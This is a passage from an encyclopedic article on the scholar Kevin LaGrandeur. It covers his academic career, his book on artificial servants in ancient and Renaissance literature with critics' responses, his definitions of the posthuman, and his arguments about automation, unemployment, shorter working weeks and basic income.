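# Kevin LaGrandeur: career, scholarship on artificial servants, and views on AI

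## Career: from English and economics to AI ethics

Kevin LaGrandeur is an American scholar of English literature who writes about artificial intelligence. He joined the New York Institute of Technology (NYIT), a private university, in 1999, and he is a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank on the social use of new technology. He is best known for *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture* (2013), a book about artificial servants in Renaissance and earlier writing. He has also published on automation and employment, the regulation of AI, and the posthuman, a term he uses for the condition in which humans and intelligent technology become increasingly intertwined.

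People consult LaGrandeur, a Renaissance scholar, about AI because his book is about artificial servants, meaning made beings or systems that do their maker's work. Writers imagined such servants centuries before anyone could build a computer, and LaGrandeur reads their stories for what they suggest about the promises and dangers of artificial servants today. His degrees are in English and economics, not computing. He approaches AI as a historian and critic, and his arguments draw on history, ethics and policy more than on technical work of his own.

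### Degrees and university posts

LaGrandeur began as a pre-medical student, then switched to English and economics and took degrees in both, according to *Kevin LaGrandeur, New York Institute of Technology* (LaGrandeur, 2017), a short profile under his own name on the IEET's website. He wanted a career without the usual barriers between disciplines, and said that for someone with his mix of interests "a university like NYIT is a great fit".

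Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Kevin LaGrandeur* gives the fullest outline of dates. LaGrandeur sits on the advisory board of the foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, so this is a friendly biography and not a university record. It lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of California, Davis, one in English and one in economics, followed by a master's degree in English and a 1992 doctorate from the University of California, Irvine. The Org's *Kevin Lagrandeur*, an entry on a professional profile website, lists the same two universities. The subject of the doctorate varies slightly between profiles. It is "English Aesthetic Philosophy" in Lifeboat Foundation's biography and "English and Philosophy" in Global Posthuman Network's *Posthuman Envisioning and Manifesting*, a page about an international network of scholars and artists. The Org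 describes a doctorate in English with a focus on aesthetic philosophy (the philosophy of art and beauty), which would explain both versions.

He taught at Hofstra University, on Long Island, from 1992 to 1999 and directed its Writing Center from 1994 to 1998. His rank there is uncertain. The Org lists him as an assistant and then associate professor, while Lifeboat Foundation mentions only assistant professor. The second account is more plausible because he started at NYIT as an assistant professor in 1999, although professors can lose rank when they change universities.

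He became an associate professor at NYIT in 2003 and a full professor in 2014, and he directed the technical writing programs from 2000 to 2016. Parts of this history have better support than a friendly biography. New York Tech's staff page, *Kevin LaGrandeur*, confirms that he arrived in 1999, and the IEET described him as associate professor and director of technical writing when it announced his fellowship in January 2013.

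Sources disagree about when he left NYIT. The Org says his post there ended in September 2021. This is consistent with the University of Zaragoza's *Kevin LaGrandeur*, a biography for a Spanish research project, which calls him professor emeritus, the usual title for a retired professor. However, the NYIT staff page still listed him as a professor in 2025, as did the IEET's list of fellows in May 2026. Neither entry mentions any book or post later than 2017, so both appear to be outdated. Retirement in 2021 is much more likely, though only The Org gives the month.

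### Computers in the English classroom

LaGrandeur's first work on technology was about teaching. When IEET (2013) announced his appointment, it wrote that he had been interested in digital technology, culture and English studies since the early 1990s, and called him an early adopter of digital tools in the English classroom. The grants listed in the announcement are examples of this work.

The first was a software grant from the Daedalus Corporation, which ran from 1993 to 1996 and helped him develop computer-interactive writing courses at Hofstra. In 1995 the federal National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) paid for him to join a summer research seminar on computers and English studies. Two years later Hofstra's Center for Teaching Excellence gave him a fellowship to design a course for his colleagues on computer-assisted instruction. After he moved to NYIT, he had a grant in 2001 to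 develop online course materials for disabled veterans and another in 2001–2002 for a curriculum in web design and web communication. In the autumn of 2002 he took part in a grant project to build an online training site for New York State teachers. He also served on the educational technology committees of two universities, chaired one of the committees for two years, and reviewed applications for NYIT's educational technology grants.

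Alongside this he wrote about digital rhetoric, the study of persuasion in electronic media. His articles appeared in journals such as *Computers & Texts* and *Computers and the Humanities*, and he contributed a chapter to *Eloquent Images*, a collection on word and image in new media. In a first-person profile for NYCDH, a network of digital humanities scholars in New York City, he listed digital rhetoric, teaching with computers, and machine ethics among the subjects of his articles, and said his main interest was the history of technology and how it is reflected in literature and in present-day intelligent machines.

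None of the listed teaching grants was for work on AI, so it would be an oversimplification to call them the first stage of his AI ethics. But they gave him about ten years of practical experience with a question he returns to in his later writing, which is what happens when people hand part of a skilled job to a machine. A writing teacher who brings software into a course has to decide which parts of the work the software should do, and someone who trains other teachers has to explain those decisions. His intellectual interest in AI developed through the book, for which he won several more grants. By the time of the 2013 notice, he had also written an opinion piece for the news agency United Press International, "The Mars Landing and Artificial Intelligence", on future protocols for developing AI, and his recent conference papers were about transhumanism (the project of enhancing human bodies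 and minds with technology) and the posthuman.

LaGrandeur remained interested in technology and teaching, but the subject became less prominent in his work. He drew on his experience with technology in education in El Podcast's *Why AI Hype is More Dangerous Than You Think*, an interview about exaggerated claims for AI. The NYIT staff page lists his fields as technology and culture, science and literature, and technology and teaching. The Lifeboat Foundation biography, which includes work from the COVID-19 pandemic, lists the history of AI and the philosophy of technology, with an emphasis on ethics and public policy, but not teaching.

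He also set out to reach readers outside universities, and in November 2017 he attended a two-day workshop in Phoenix, again with NEH money, on writing for the popular press. The workshop was for academics, particularly those whose subject is technology, according to New York Tech's *Faculty Accomplishments*. *Surviving the Machine Age*, a collection on automation and work that he edited with the sociologist James Hughes, came out the same year. He was also using an NYIT grant to work with two physicians on an alternative theory of how Shakespeare and some fellow playwrights may have died.

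Lifeboat Foundation and the University of Zaragoza say that LaGrandeur's 2013 book won a 2014 Science Fiction and Technoculture Studies Prize, but the 2017 profile under his own name lists an honorable mention for that prize. The honorable mention is probably correct, since it is the more modest and more specific claim.

### The IEET and what a fellowship there involves

Hughes, who is also a bioethicist, founded the IEET with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2004 as a US nonprofit. The institute calls its outlook "technoprogressive", meaning that it believes technological progress can be a catalyst for human development if technologies are safe and equitably distributed. This outlook also includes democratic control. The founders saw technology and democracy as two ways for people to gain control over their lives, and thought each needed the other.

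The IEET's *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) describes a debate between two camps, and the IEET stands between them. "Bioconservatives", a loose coalition of religious conservatives, some bioethicists, environmental activists and others, want to forbid human enhancement, while technology enthusiasts reject regulation. The IEET defends people's equal right to use or refuse enhancement technologies, but wants public rules on safety and access. It typically asks practical questions, such as how much clinical testing a genetic enhancement should need, or which enhancements a universal health plan should cover and which the market should provide. This position is sympathetic to enhancement, and a bioconservative would hardly accept it as neutral. It is still compatible with the views of someone like LaGrandeur, who writes about the dangers of intelligent technology and wants governments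 to act on them.

An IEET fellowship is a fairly loose affiliation. Fellows write opinion pieces, journal articles and book chapters, and IEET promotes the work on its website and in its publications. When IEET created a parallel scheme for affiliate scholars in 2010, it said it wanted closer ties with scholars "whose work we admire and would like to promote". The 2013 notice about LaGrandeur is similar in spirit, listing his achievements without mentioning any duties or project.

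LaGrandeur's appointment was separate from the funded postdoctoral fellowships that the institute also runs with partner universities. He already had a full-time post at NYIT when he accepted it. The postdoctoral fellow on AI and cognition, whom the IEET hired in 2024 with the University of Massachusetts Boston, was expected to teach one or two courses a year, publish academic articles and help organise a conference. IEET's *Research Programs* lists five research fellows of this kind across four programmes.

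The title of fellow also does not commit its holder to transhumanism. Wikipedia's article on the institute says that fellows support its mission but hold a wide range of views about emerging technologies, and that not all of them call themselves transhumanists. IEET's *Senior Fellows*, which also lists the ordinary fellows, includes the transhumanists David Pearce and Natasha Vita-More, as well as the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, the media critic Douglas Rushkoff and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. LaGrandeur's position on enhancement has to be found in his essays.

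The Org lists LaGrandeur as a fellow of the IEET from October 2012, and the IEET announced his appointment on 27 January 2013. The announcement gives no starting date, so The Org's date could be correct if the institute took about three months to announce it.

### Journals, research groups and institutes

From 2014 LaGrandeur was also active in posthumanism, the academic study of what follows once people stop seeing humans as separate and exceptional. He co-founded the New York Posthuman Research Group. Francesca Ferrando, a philosopher at New York University, lists the group's scientific board in *Projects & Community Building* as herself, LaGrandeur, Farzad Mahootian, Jim McBride and Yunus Tuncel. The group holds seasonal meetings at the university. According to the Global Posthuman Network's *About us*, larger symposiums began there in 2015 and normally took place every two years.

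LaGrandeur also helped found that series, and some of its speakers came from his other circle. Rosi Braidotti, a leading theorist of posthumanism, and Hughes gave the keynotes at the first symposium, and Vita-More gave one at the second. Posthumanists and transhumanists often have little patience with each other's aims, but LaGrandeur has spent years among both. By its tenth anniversary in 2022, the Global Posthuman Network, the wider body to which the New York group belongs, had made him co-director of educational projects with Sümeyra Buran.

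In September 2020, IEET (2020) reported that LaGrandeur had joined the boards of two new journals, *AI and Ethics* and the *Journal of Posthumanism*, and the advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation. He is also on the founding board of *Critical Posthuman and Citizenship Studies*, a book series from Rowman and Littlefield.

*AI and Ethics* matters most for his work on AI. Springer launched the journal in October 2020 for debate about the ethical, regulatory and policy implications of AI, and its *Aims and scope* invites practitioners, policy makers and the public to take part as well as academics. In *Past the tipping point?*, its editors, MacIntyre, Medsker and Moriarty (2020), wrote that the journal had been at least five years in the making. They mentioned its first peer-reviewed original work and, separately, "thought leadership pieces" by editorial board members.

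LaGrandeur's article on whether reliance on AI is safe came out the next day. New York Tech's *Faculty Accomplishments* calls it a research paper, but also says it was one of twelve that founding board members wrote for the first issue. So it seems to belong with the second group and is best read as a position paper by an invited expert. Wendell Wallach, another IEET fellow, was among the other authors (IEET, 2020).

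After NYIT, he moved closer to working mainly on AI ethics. According to The Org, he has been director of research and academic affairs at the Global AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit in Paris, since July 2022, and also sits on its board. One of its founders, Emmanuel Goffi, is a philosopher who served for 27 years in the French Air Force and worked on the ethics of autonomous weapons, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *Emmanuel Goffi*. The institute is particularly concerned that AI ethics should make room for different cultures' moral ideas. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Global AI Ethics Institute* describes its aim as preventing a "cultural hegemony" that could threaten human dignity and international stability.

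He has also taken the subject to officials and businesses. On 6 June 2023 he spoke about AI and jobs to what his biography in Meetup's *Ethics, Education & the Ethos of AI* calls a segment of the European Parliament. The biography also lists him on a committee to draw up United Nations guidelines for the use of worker voice data, a term that usually means what workers report about their conditions. The biography, which was publicity for a talk, does not identify the part of the Parliament or the UN body involved, so it is hard to judge how significant either engagement was.

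The talk took place in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 11 February 2025. Santa Fe Business Incubator's *El Sailon* billed LaGrandeur as a speaker with more than 25 years of teaching, writing and speaking about technology and society. He shared the programme with Andrew Sedillo, who runs short skills courses at New Mexico State University. The public record for 2026 shows little more than that he was still on the IEET's list of fellows in May.

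## Artificial servants in Renaissance literature and the idea of the posthuman

In *Androids and Intelligent Networks in Early Modern Literature and Culture*, LaGrandeur (2013) set out to show that the idea of the robot servant is much older than the twentieth century. He follows stories about artificial servants, which he calls "artificial slaves", from ancient Greece to the plays of Shakespeare's time. The first part of the book covers servants that look human, such as mechanical figures, creatures made by alchemy and talking brass heads. The second covers groups of spirits that work together for one master.

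His thesis is that these servants represent both their makers' ambitions and society's sense that those ambitions are dangerous. He states this in *Artificial Slaves, and Their Relevance Today* (LaGrandeur, 2013), a summary of the book for the IEET. His reasoning begins with Aristotle.

### Aristotle's self-working tools

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BCE, Aristotle defines slaves by their function, treating them as living tools that can follow orders. He then imagines a shuttle that weaves by itself and a plectrum that plays the lyre unaided. With tools like these, he writes, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. LaGrandeur considers this the first discussion of an artificial servant. If only the function matters, a loom can replace a person without looking human.

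Aristotle also describes the slave as a living but separate part of the master's body. LaGrandeur takes this to mean that a servant works like a prosthesis, extending what the master can do, mentally as well as physically. In a later chapter, which Sawyer quotes at length in *Forward and Backward* (2021), LaGrandeur gives the example of a slave who teaches the master's children and so adds knowledge that the master would otherwise lack.

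A tool that can understand an order can also refuse it. In a review in *Science Fiction Studies*, Willis (2014) notes that LaGrandeur compares rebellious spirits to the war captives in Aristotle, who had been aristocrats at home and resisted being slaves. A master who acts through intelligent servants can do more, but has less direct control over what gets done. LaGrandeur describes this as distributed agency, in which the power to act spreads from a person to the tools and servants acting for them. The master enjoys the added power but fears being displaced, and at the extreme ends up ruled by the servant.

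LaGrandeur reads Aristotle generously. He says Aristotle remarks on how much better life would be with intelligent tools, and in the later chapter he presents such machines as Aristotle's best solution to the problems of owning slaves. In the *Politics*, however, Aristotle uses the self-working loom to help explain why masters need slaves, since no such loom exists, and then defends slavery. He also distinguishes tools that produce things, like a shuttle, from slaves, who assist with the business of living, so even a perfect loom would not obviously replace a personal attendant. The point about function still holds, but there is little sign that Aristotle was looking for a technical alternative to slavery.

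### Friar Bacon's brass head

The book's clearest case of a single artificial servant comes from Robert Greene's comedy *Friar Bacon and Friar Bungay*, from about 1589. Greene drew on an old legend of a talking metal head. According to Tedium (2022), William of Malmesbury wrote down the first recorded version around 1125, about Gerbert of Aurillac, who became Pope Sylvester II. The poet John Gower told a similar story about the English bishop Robert Grosseteste. Greene's hero is Roger Bacon, a real thirteenth-century friar and scholar whom later legend turned into a magician.

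Bacon wants the head to surround England with a wall of brass and to lecture on philosophy. LaGrandeur compares the head to a fictional robot. He also compares it to a modern computer because it is supposed to answer difficult questions.

The project fails at the last moment. Bacon has worked on the head for seven years, and he and his fellow magician Bungay have watched it for sixty days, waiting for it to speak. Exhausted, Bacon goes to sleep and tells his servant Miles to wake him at the first word. The head says "Time is", which Miles thinks too trivial to wake anyone for. Later it says "Time was", and Miles jokes instead of waking Bacon. Finally it says "Time is past", lightning flashes, and a hand appears with a hammer and smashes the head before Bacon wakes.

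For LaGrandeur, the head represents its maker's dream of dominance over nature, his own destiny and, indirectly, other people. He had already written about the head in the article *Do Medieval and Renaissance Androids Presage the Posthuman?* (LaGrandeur, 2010), where he argued that all the makers in the stories he examined risk losing control of their creations, which puts their own agency in doubt.

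The part about ambition fits the play very well, but the part about control fits less well because the head never disobeys anyone. The servant who fails is Miles, a human being. Gower tells his version as a warning against sloth, and in it Grosseteste also loses seven years' work through a moment's neglect. LaGrandeur could reply that Bacon's great power depends on somebody else's attention, and that this is what distributed agency means. That seems right, but it is true of delegation in general, including a king's reliance on a sentry who might fall asleep.

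A better example of a dangerous device in the same play is Bacon's magic glass, which shows distant events. Two students look into it, watch their fathers kill each other in a duel, and then stab each other to death. The glass worked correctly and showed the students what they asked to see, but Bacon breaks it and gives up magic.

Willis objects that LaGrandeur describes the brass head as a human invention animated by a "mysterious natural force", when it is a container for a demon. Greene's text mostly supports her. Bacon says that he made the demon Belcephon hammer out the brass, and that the head will speak "by the enchanting forces of the devil", though he does not quite say that a demon lives inside it. The power is still demonic, which weakens the comparison with a robot, because a robot's power is not supernatural.

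### Spirits as servant networks

In the second half of the book, LaGrandeur no longer requires an artificial servant to be a manufactured object. Shakespeare's Prospero and Marlowe's Faustus conjure spirits instead of building anything. LaGrandeur counts these spirits as artificial because the magician binds them into a system that carries out his will. He calls this system a servant network and compares it to networked computers. Aristotle's emphasis on function allows him to include such a network, since it need not resemble a person.

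In *The Tempest*, Prospero rules an island through spirits. LaGrandeur argues that Prospero joins the island's living things and even its environment into one intelligent machine. Ariel is its "user interface", the part that the master deals with, and LaGrandeur compares Ariel to the voice of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The comparison fits much of the plot. Ariel raises the storm, lures Prince Ferdinand to Prospero's daughter, appears as a harpy to terrify Prospero's enemies and directs the wedding masque. Prospero also gives Ariel power over the lesser spirits and sends Ariel to fetch them. LaGrandeur includes the enslaved islander Caliban in the network too, and Sawyer points to Caliban's practical work, from finding fresh water to carrying wood.

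Prospero's control takes constant effort. During the masque he remembers that Caliban is plotting to murder him, and he has to break off the show. According to Willis, LaGrandeur concludes that Prospero gives up magic largely because he recognises the dangerous tensions in the system he has built. That is plausible as one motive, but Shakespeare seems at least as interested in mercy as in control. The plot against Prospero fails easily, and he changes his mind after Ariel describes his prisoners' suffering and says that a human would pity them.

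Doctor Faustus is a less careful master. He sells his soul for the services of Mephistopheles, whom LaGrandeur reads as the interface to a hidden network of demons. When Mephistopheles first appears, Faustus finds him too ugly and orders him to come back as a Franciscan friar. In the later chapter, LaGrandeur compares this disguise to software that hides its complicated workings behind a familiar surface and so makes its user less wary. Sawyer calls the connection compelling and builds on it, arguing that Faustus is no more autonomous than the demon he thinks he commands.

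According to Willis, LaGrandeur reads Marlowe's *Doctor Faustus* as a satire on lazy thinking, in which Faustus might have succeeded if he had taken the time to learn the "white" magic that his friends Cornelius and Valdes offered to teach him. Many critics instead see the play as an orthodox warning against sin or the tragedy of a heroic over-reacher. Willis finds it odd that LaGrandeur plays down what Mephistopheles says about conjuring. In the play, Mephistopheles says he came of his own accord, because devils hurry to anyone who curses God in the hope of getting that person's soul. He also says he serves Lucifer and needs Lucifer's permission to serve Faustus. If Mephistopheles is an interface, the system behind him belongs to Lucifer from the beginning, and Faustus never had the control that the chapter's title, "Losing Control of the Apparatus", suggests he loses.

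### Did anyone worry about the servant?

A reader of LaGrandeur's summary asked him whether anyone before modern times had discussed the "Creator's dilemma". The dilemma is that if a machine became intelligent enough to need free will, its maker could no longer ethically treat it as an instrument.

LaGrandeur answered that Western cultures of the past showed little evidence of it because of how they rationalised slavery. Most people accepted Aristotle's view that some intelligent beings are naturally subservient to others, and they mostly used language to decide which ones. The Greeks, he wrote, thought anyone who did not speak Greek was subhuman. The golem of Jewish tradition, a figure of earth brought to life by ritual, counted as subhuman because it was not very intelligent, was made by a human and, most importantly, was mute.

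He gave the evidence in a talk the following year, *Ancient Definitions of Personhood* (LaGrandeur, 2014). In 1291 the Jewish scholar Bahya ben Asher explained that an early golem-maker could give his creature a soul that moved it but not the rational soul that produces speech. Similarly, the Renaissance writer Cornelius Agrippa grouped the homunculus, an artificial human grown from semen, with automata and thought such things had no soul. An earlier book of magic, the *Book of the Cow*, has a recipe for a homunculus that includes cutting it open alive for fluids that would supposedly let its maker walk on water. LaGrandeur notes how casually the book treats this. He also makes a connection to real slavery, since sixteenth-century defenders of the enslavement of American Indians used Aristotle in the same way to claim that their victims lacked reason.

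The talk also qualifies his earlier answer. William of Auvergne, a thirteenth-century bishop, condemned the *Book of the Cow* because he thought it wrong to create artificial animals just to kill them for other purposes. That objection is close to a concern for the creatures themselves. Most of the other objections LaGrandeur found were about God. The theologian Alonso Tostado, for example, worried that making a homunculus would force God to give it a soul.

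Muteness cannot be the whole explanation, because many of these servants talk. Bacon built his head to speak, and the homunculus in the *Book of the Cow* tells its owner about distant events. In *The Tempest*, Ariel reminds Prospero that he has promised freedom, and Caliban complains that he was his own king before Prospero came. Both servants make these moral claims themselves. LaGrandeur counts Ariel and Caliban among the artificial servants, although nobody manufactured them. His answer therefore holds for the golem and most of the homunculus literature but needs an exception for Shakespeare.

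### Reviews and the problem of likeness

Routledge's page for the book and an IEET notice confirm that its 2014 prize was an honorable mention. But IEET's 2017 announcement of the paperback, *Kevin LaGrandeur published new book Artificial Slaves*, says that the book won.

Willis calls the book "fascinating and original" and thinks it makes very familiar plays strange again. Her main objection is that the constant comparisons with robots and computer networks will strike some readers as anachronistic, or at least as insensitive to the complicated relationship between science and magic. She argues that calling Ariel and Mephistopheles nodes or interfaces goes too far in denying that they act for themselves. Magicians often had to bargain with spirits, and conjuring could look a lot like prayer. She also notes that the devil is missing from almost all of the discussion.

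She does not reject the comparison, though. Many magicians did want demons to obey like machines, and Renaissance descriptions of large groups of demons often make it hard to tell which demon is responsible for what. She credits LaGrandeur with drawing attention to neglected questions about this.

Other reviewers liked the book's range. The publisher quotes the historian Elly Truitt's review in *Renaissance Quarterly* (2014), which calls the book ambitious and a complement to recent work on automata. In a passage that the IEET reprinted from a review in *Configurations*, Ernest Rufleth (2016) praises LaGrandeur for drawing on fields from mythology to computer science, and gives his use of systems theory on Prospero's and Faustus's servants as an example of how he connects past and present ways of thinking. These excerpts were chosen to sell the book, so they are weak evidence about its faults.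 Later scholars have also used the book. According to the British Society for Literature and Science's review of *The Human and the Machine in Literature and Culture*, that volume's introduction draws on LaGrandeur, among other writers, for the racial and colonial side of automation.

LaGrandeur sometimes claims more than the likeness between old stories and modern machines can show. He writes that modern cyberneticists, who study control and communication in machines and living things, "directly descend" from the independent, experimental thinkers feared in these stories. To show descent, he would need evidence that people passed the ideas on. Resemblance isn't enough, particularly when the critic has picked the examples and described them in the vocabulary of computing. The history of automata doesn't easily supply that evidence either. According to a review of *The Automaton in English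 Renaissance Literature*, a collection of essays, early modern automata rarely expressed a mechanistic view of the world and more often suggested magic. LaGrandeur accepts that magic and science overlapped in this period, but the overlap makes it harder to trace a line from conjurers to cyberneticists.

It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the stories resemble modern worries because they describe a similar situation, even if no one passed the ideas down. Anyone who hands work to something intelligent enough to do it unsupervised gives up some control, whether the worker is a demon, a computer or an employee. Economists call the human version the principal-agent problem. On this reading, the stories are good evidence that people saw the problem early, but very little evidence about how a particular machine will behave. This matters when LaGrandeur uses the same stories as warnings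 about present-day AI.

### The posthuman, posthumanism and transhumanism

LaGrandeur connects brass heads to the posthuman by reasoning that if a servant can be defined by what it does and not by how it looks, so can a human being. In the 2010 article, he argued that medieval and Renaissance androids anticipate "in a broad sense" the questions about selfhood that cyborgs raise today, including the fear that humans will be diminished. He went further in the book's last chapter where, according to Willis, he sides with the literary critic Katherine Hayles, who holds that "we have always been posthuman" because people have never been truly independent of their tools and surroundings.

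His best-known statement on the subject is a short 2014 essay, *What is the Difference between Posthumanism and Transhumanism?* (LaGrandeur, 2014). He defines three terms in it:

- The posthuman is not only the growing entanglement of humans and intelligent technology but also a projected state in which we judge humanness by how a being operates, for instance whether it is sentient, empathic and intelligent, and no longer by its appearance.
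- The transhuman, or transhumanism, can draw on any kind of emerging science, and its aim is to enhance normal abilities and not merely to repair lost ones.
- Posthumanism takes up the problem that the posthuman creates. If humans are one kind of information-processing system among many, they are no longer exceptional, and scholars have to work out how to think about a self without that privilege.

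LaGrandeur distinguishes the posthuman, which is mainly about digital technology and systems entangled with other systems, from transhumanism, which emphasises neither. For example, a person taking a drug to live longer would fit the transhumanist project without being much entangled with intelligent machines.

LaGrandeur's argument against human exceptionalism depends on the large assumption that information is the essence of all intelligent systems and bodies merely carry it. He concludes that there is no meaningful difference between humans and intelligent machines only if this is true. People who think that a living body matters to feeling or consciousness can reject the premise, and Hayles would side with them. LaGrandeur cites her for the idea that bodies will become fashion accessories, but in *How We Became Posthuman* she describes this as her nightmare.

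"Function" also means something different in Aristotle than in LaGrandeur. For Aristotle, a slave's function is to serve somebody else, an idea that helped to justify treating people as tools. LaGrandeur uses the word for the posthuman's own capacities, such as empathy, and this sense could help protect beings that are not human. He gave a mistaken example of such protection, writing that the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American legal group, had recently won legal personhood for certain great apes. New York courts had turned down the group's first petitions in December 2013, and it had won no such ruling by the time of the essay.

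John Danaher, who writes on law and the philosophy of technology, mentioned LaGrandeur's essay in a piece for the IEET as one of a group of discussions of this kind, which he said he had rarely found illuminating. He did not explain what was wrong with the essay. He preferred a scheme from the philosopher David Roden, who distinguishes humanism, transhumanism and two kinds of posthumanism. Critical posthumanists deny that humans were ever the unified, self-governing beings that humanists describe. Speculative posthumanists hold that our technological descendants could become so different that they are no longer human. Roden places transhumanism largely within humanism because transhumanists want more of the qualities humanists admire, such as reason and autonomy.

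Danaher's preference is reasonable, because Roden separates a claim about what people are from a claim about what may replace them, and LaGrandeur tends to conflate the two. In his 2013 book, LaGrandeur says that humans have always been posthuman. In his 2014 essay, he describes the posthuman as both something already under way and a projected future state. In a 2015 book review, he calls it the state that transhumanists aspire to, in which our species is "both morally and physically improved" and perhaps immortal.

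The philosopher Daryl Wennemann quotes that last definition in *The Concept of the Posthuman* (Wennemann, 2016) and tries to make the vocabulary more precise. He marks "human" with a B for the biological sense and an M for the moral sense, meaning a person. A robot could therefore be posthuman in the biological sense but still human in the moral one. He also marks whether a change is an improvement or a decline. This exposes an assumption in LaGrandeur's 2015 wording that physical and moral improvement go together. Wennemann's counterexample is Khan, the *Star Trek* villain, who is superior to ordinary people in ability but a moral monster.

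The notation is cumbersome, with labels such as "pRhB/M+", and few people seem likely to use it. It also suits the 2015 definition much better than the 2014 one. Wennemann's labels describe what kind of being someone has become, but a person can become increasingly entangled with intelligent technology while remaining biologically human and morally much the same.

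## Automation and the future of work

*What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) suggests that Aristotle's passage on a self-working shuttle, which LaGrandeur treats as the first artificial servant, may be the earliest discussion of machines replacing workers. The modern term, technological unemployment, means that machines take over work faster than new work appears. LaGrandeur, who has a degree in economics, took up the subject in March 2017 with an opinion piece and a book.

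### Robots or foreign competition?

The opinion piece ran in *USA Today* early in Donald Trump's first presidency, when Trump was promising to stop companies from sending American jobs abroad. LaGrandeur argued that the real threat was robots and computers, according to *Kevin LaGrandeur on Surviving the Rise of Machines* (2017), a summary by his university, NYIT. He expected automation to eventually bring cheaper goods, economic growth and more jobs, but he saw a real possibility of mass technological unemployment in the short term and thought "outmoded protectionism" would not solve it.

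The case against protectionism is strong. Even if a government presses a company to keep a factory at home, the company can still automate the work, and high wages give it a reason to. The Week cited Carrier, an air conditioner maker that had planned to move work to Mexico. The head of its parent company said automation would probably eliminate about 800 of the jobs instead.

In better evidence published the same month, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that adding one robot per thousand workers put as many as six people out of work and cut wages by up to 0.75%, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs*.

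This supports the claim that robots eliminate jobs, but not the claim that they eliminate more jobs than trade does. Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, rejected the robot explanation entirely. In a passage quoted by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, they blamed weak job and wage growth on policy decisions about globalization, collective bargaining, labor standards and unemployment. The estimates available at the time also suggested that trade had eliminated more jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed at most 670,000 lost jobs to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, while an earlier paper that Acemoglu co-wrote attributed at least two million to Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011. The comparison isn't decisive, because robots are only one kind of automation and the effects of software are harder to count. Still, LaGrandeur had better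 support for his claim that protectionism can't stop automation than for his claim that automation was the bigger threat.

### The case in *Surviving the Machine Age*

LaGrandeur and Hughes (2017) made the argument at greater length in *Surviving the Machine Age*, a ten-chapter collection whose introduction they wrote together. An early draft of the introduction, *Robots and Unemployment in the Early Twenty-First Century*, is online, and its main headings match those of the published chapter.

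The editors begin by admitting that people have wrongly predicted mass unemployment for two hundred years. Factories hired workers as farm work declined, and offices and services did the same as factory work declined. They ask whether the rapidly falling cost of computing and robotics will make the next few decades different.

They give figures on both sides. A 2016 working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that about 9% of jobs were at high risk of automation, both in the United States and across 21 member countries. A German engineering trade group pointed out that the country's car industry increased its workforce by 13% between 2010 and 2015 while its stock of robots grew by 17%. On the other side, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in 2013 that almost half of American jobs could be automated in the coming decades. Boston Consulting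 Group expected automation to cut labor costs and the demand for labor by an average of 16% within ten years, and the research firm Gartner expected machines to replace a third of US jobs by 2025.

The gap between 9% and almost half comes mostly from the unit of measurement. Frey and Osborne assumed machines could take over whole occupations. The OECD paper looked at the separate tasks within each job, and most jobs include some that are hard to automate. A McKinsey analysis reported by The Week similarly found that existing technology could automate nearly half of all work tasks but fewer than 5% of jobs entirely.

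LaGrandeur and Hughes lean towards the gloomier forecasts and refer to a "preponderance of pessimism". Counting forecasts is a poor way to choose between them, though, particularly when some come from consultancies. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, which is different from what employers would choose to do. Gartner's prediction has since failed badly.

In discussing which workers are at risk, the editors mainly argue that automation has moved up the income scale. Robots began displacing car workers in the 1960s. By 2016, chatbots were answering customers, algorithms were replacing traders, and a program called Wordsmith was producing 1,000 stories a month for the Associated Press. The editors also describe an Australian robot designed to lay 1,000 bricks an hour. Still, they thought manual, repetitive and number-based work was the most vulnerable, and jobs involving creative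 solutions or managing people were safer, so they expected low-paid workers to suffer first.

The editors think this time may be different, partly because of this breadth. If machines take over office work as well as factory work, displaced workers have fewer other jobs to move into. The editors also think the process is speeding up. Another of their reasons is the decline of American unions. In earlier industrial revolutions, they argue, unions eventually gave workers enough power to demand better conditions. They fear a return of the violence that ran from the Luddites, who smashed looms in early nineteenth-century England, to the American labor conflicts of the 1900s. On this point they are closer to Mishel and Bivens than the opinion piece suggests, since both pairs think bargaining power affects how workers fare.

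The editors are also less confident about the long run than LaGrandeur was in *USA Today*. They "hope" that new technology will again create more work, and suggest that brain implants could let people do jobs nobody can yet imagine. But they accept that many people might refuse implants, and that the new jobs would not close the gap between rich and poor.

### How the remedies are meant to help

In the opinion piece, LaGrandeur proposed a shorter working week, a basic income and payment for personal data. The introduction explains how each would work.

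A shorter week spreads the available work among more people. The editors propose six-hour days, and their main example is the orthopedics unit of a hospital in Gothenburg, Sweden. It moved 89 nurses and doctors to six-hour days and hired 15 more people, at a cost of about $123,000 a month. Staff almost stopped calling in sick, and the unit performed 20% more operations, which brought in extra income.

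The example is encouraging for the hospital but less so as a cure for unemployment. If the staff previously worked eight-hour days, replacing all the lost hours would have taken about 30 new people, twice as many as the unit hired. The productivity gains that make shorter days affordable also reduce the need for extra workers. A hospital with a waiting list can use its gains to treat more patients, but a firm with no unmet demand may not need to hire anyone.

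A basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In the editors' version, it would replace unemployment insurance, welfare payments and food stamps. People who lost their jobs could meet their basic needs while they retrained, and they would keep whatever they earned, so taking a job would never leave them worse off. The editors also expect it to save money, because officials would no longer have to monitor recipients.

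They respond to the worry that people would stop working by pointing out that many American retirees work even though they receive Social Security. Finland later tested this more directly with a two-year trial of payments to 2,000 unemployed people, which began in 2017. The payments did not discourage work, but recipients worked only slightly more than the comparison group.

Cost is the harder objection to a basic income. The editors quote an estimate from *The Economist* that a Swiss basic income would cost about 30% of GDP. They respond partly by looking for new sources of money, including personal data.

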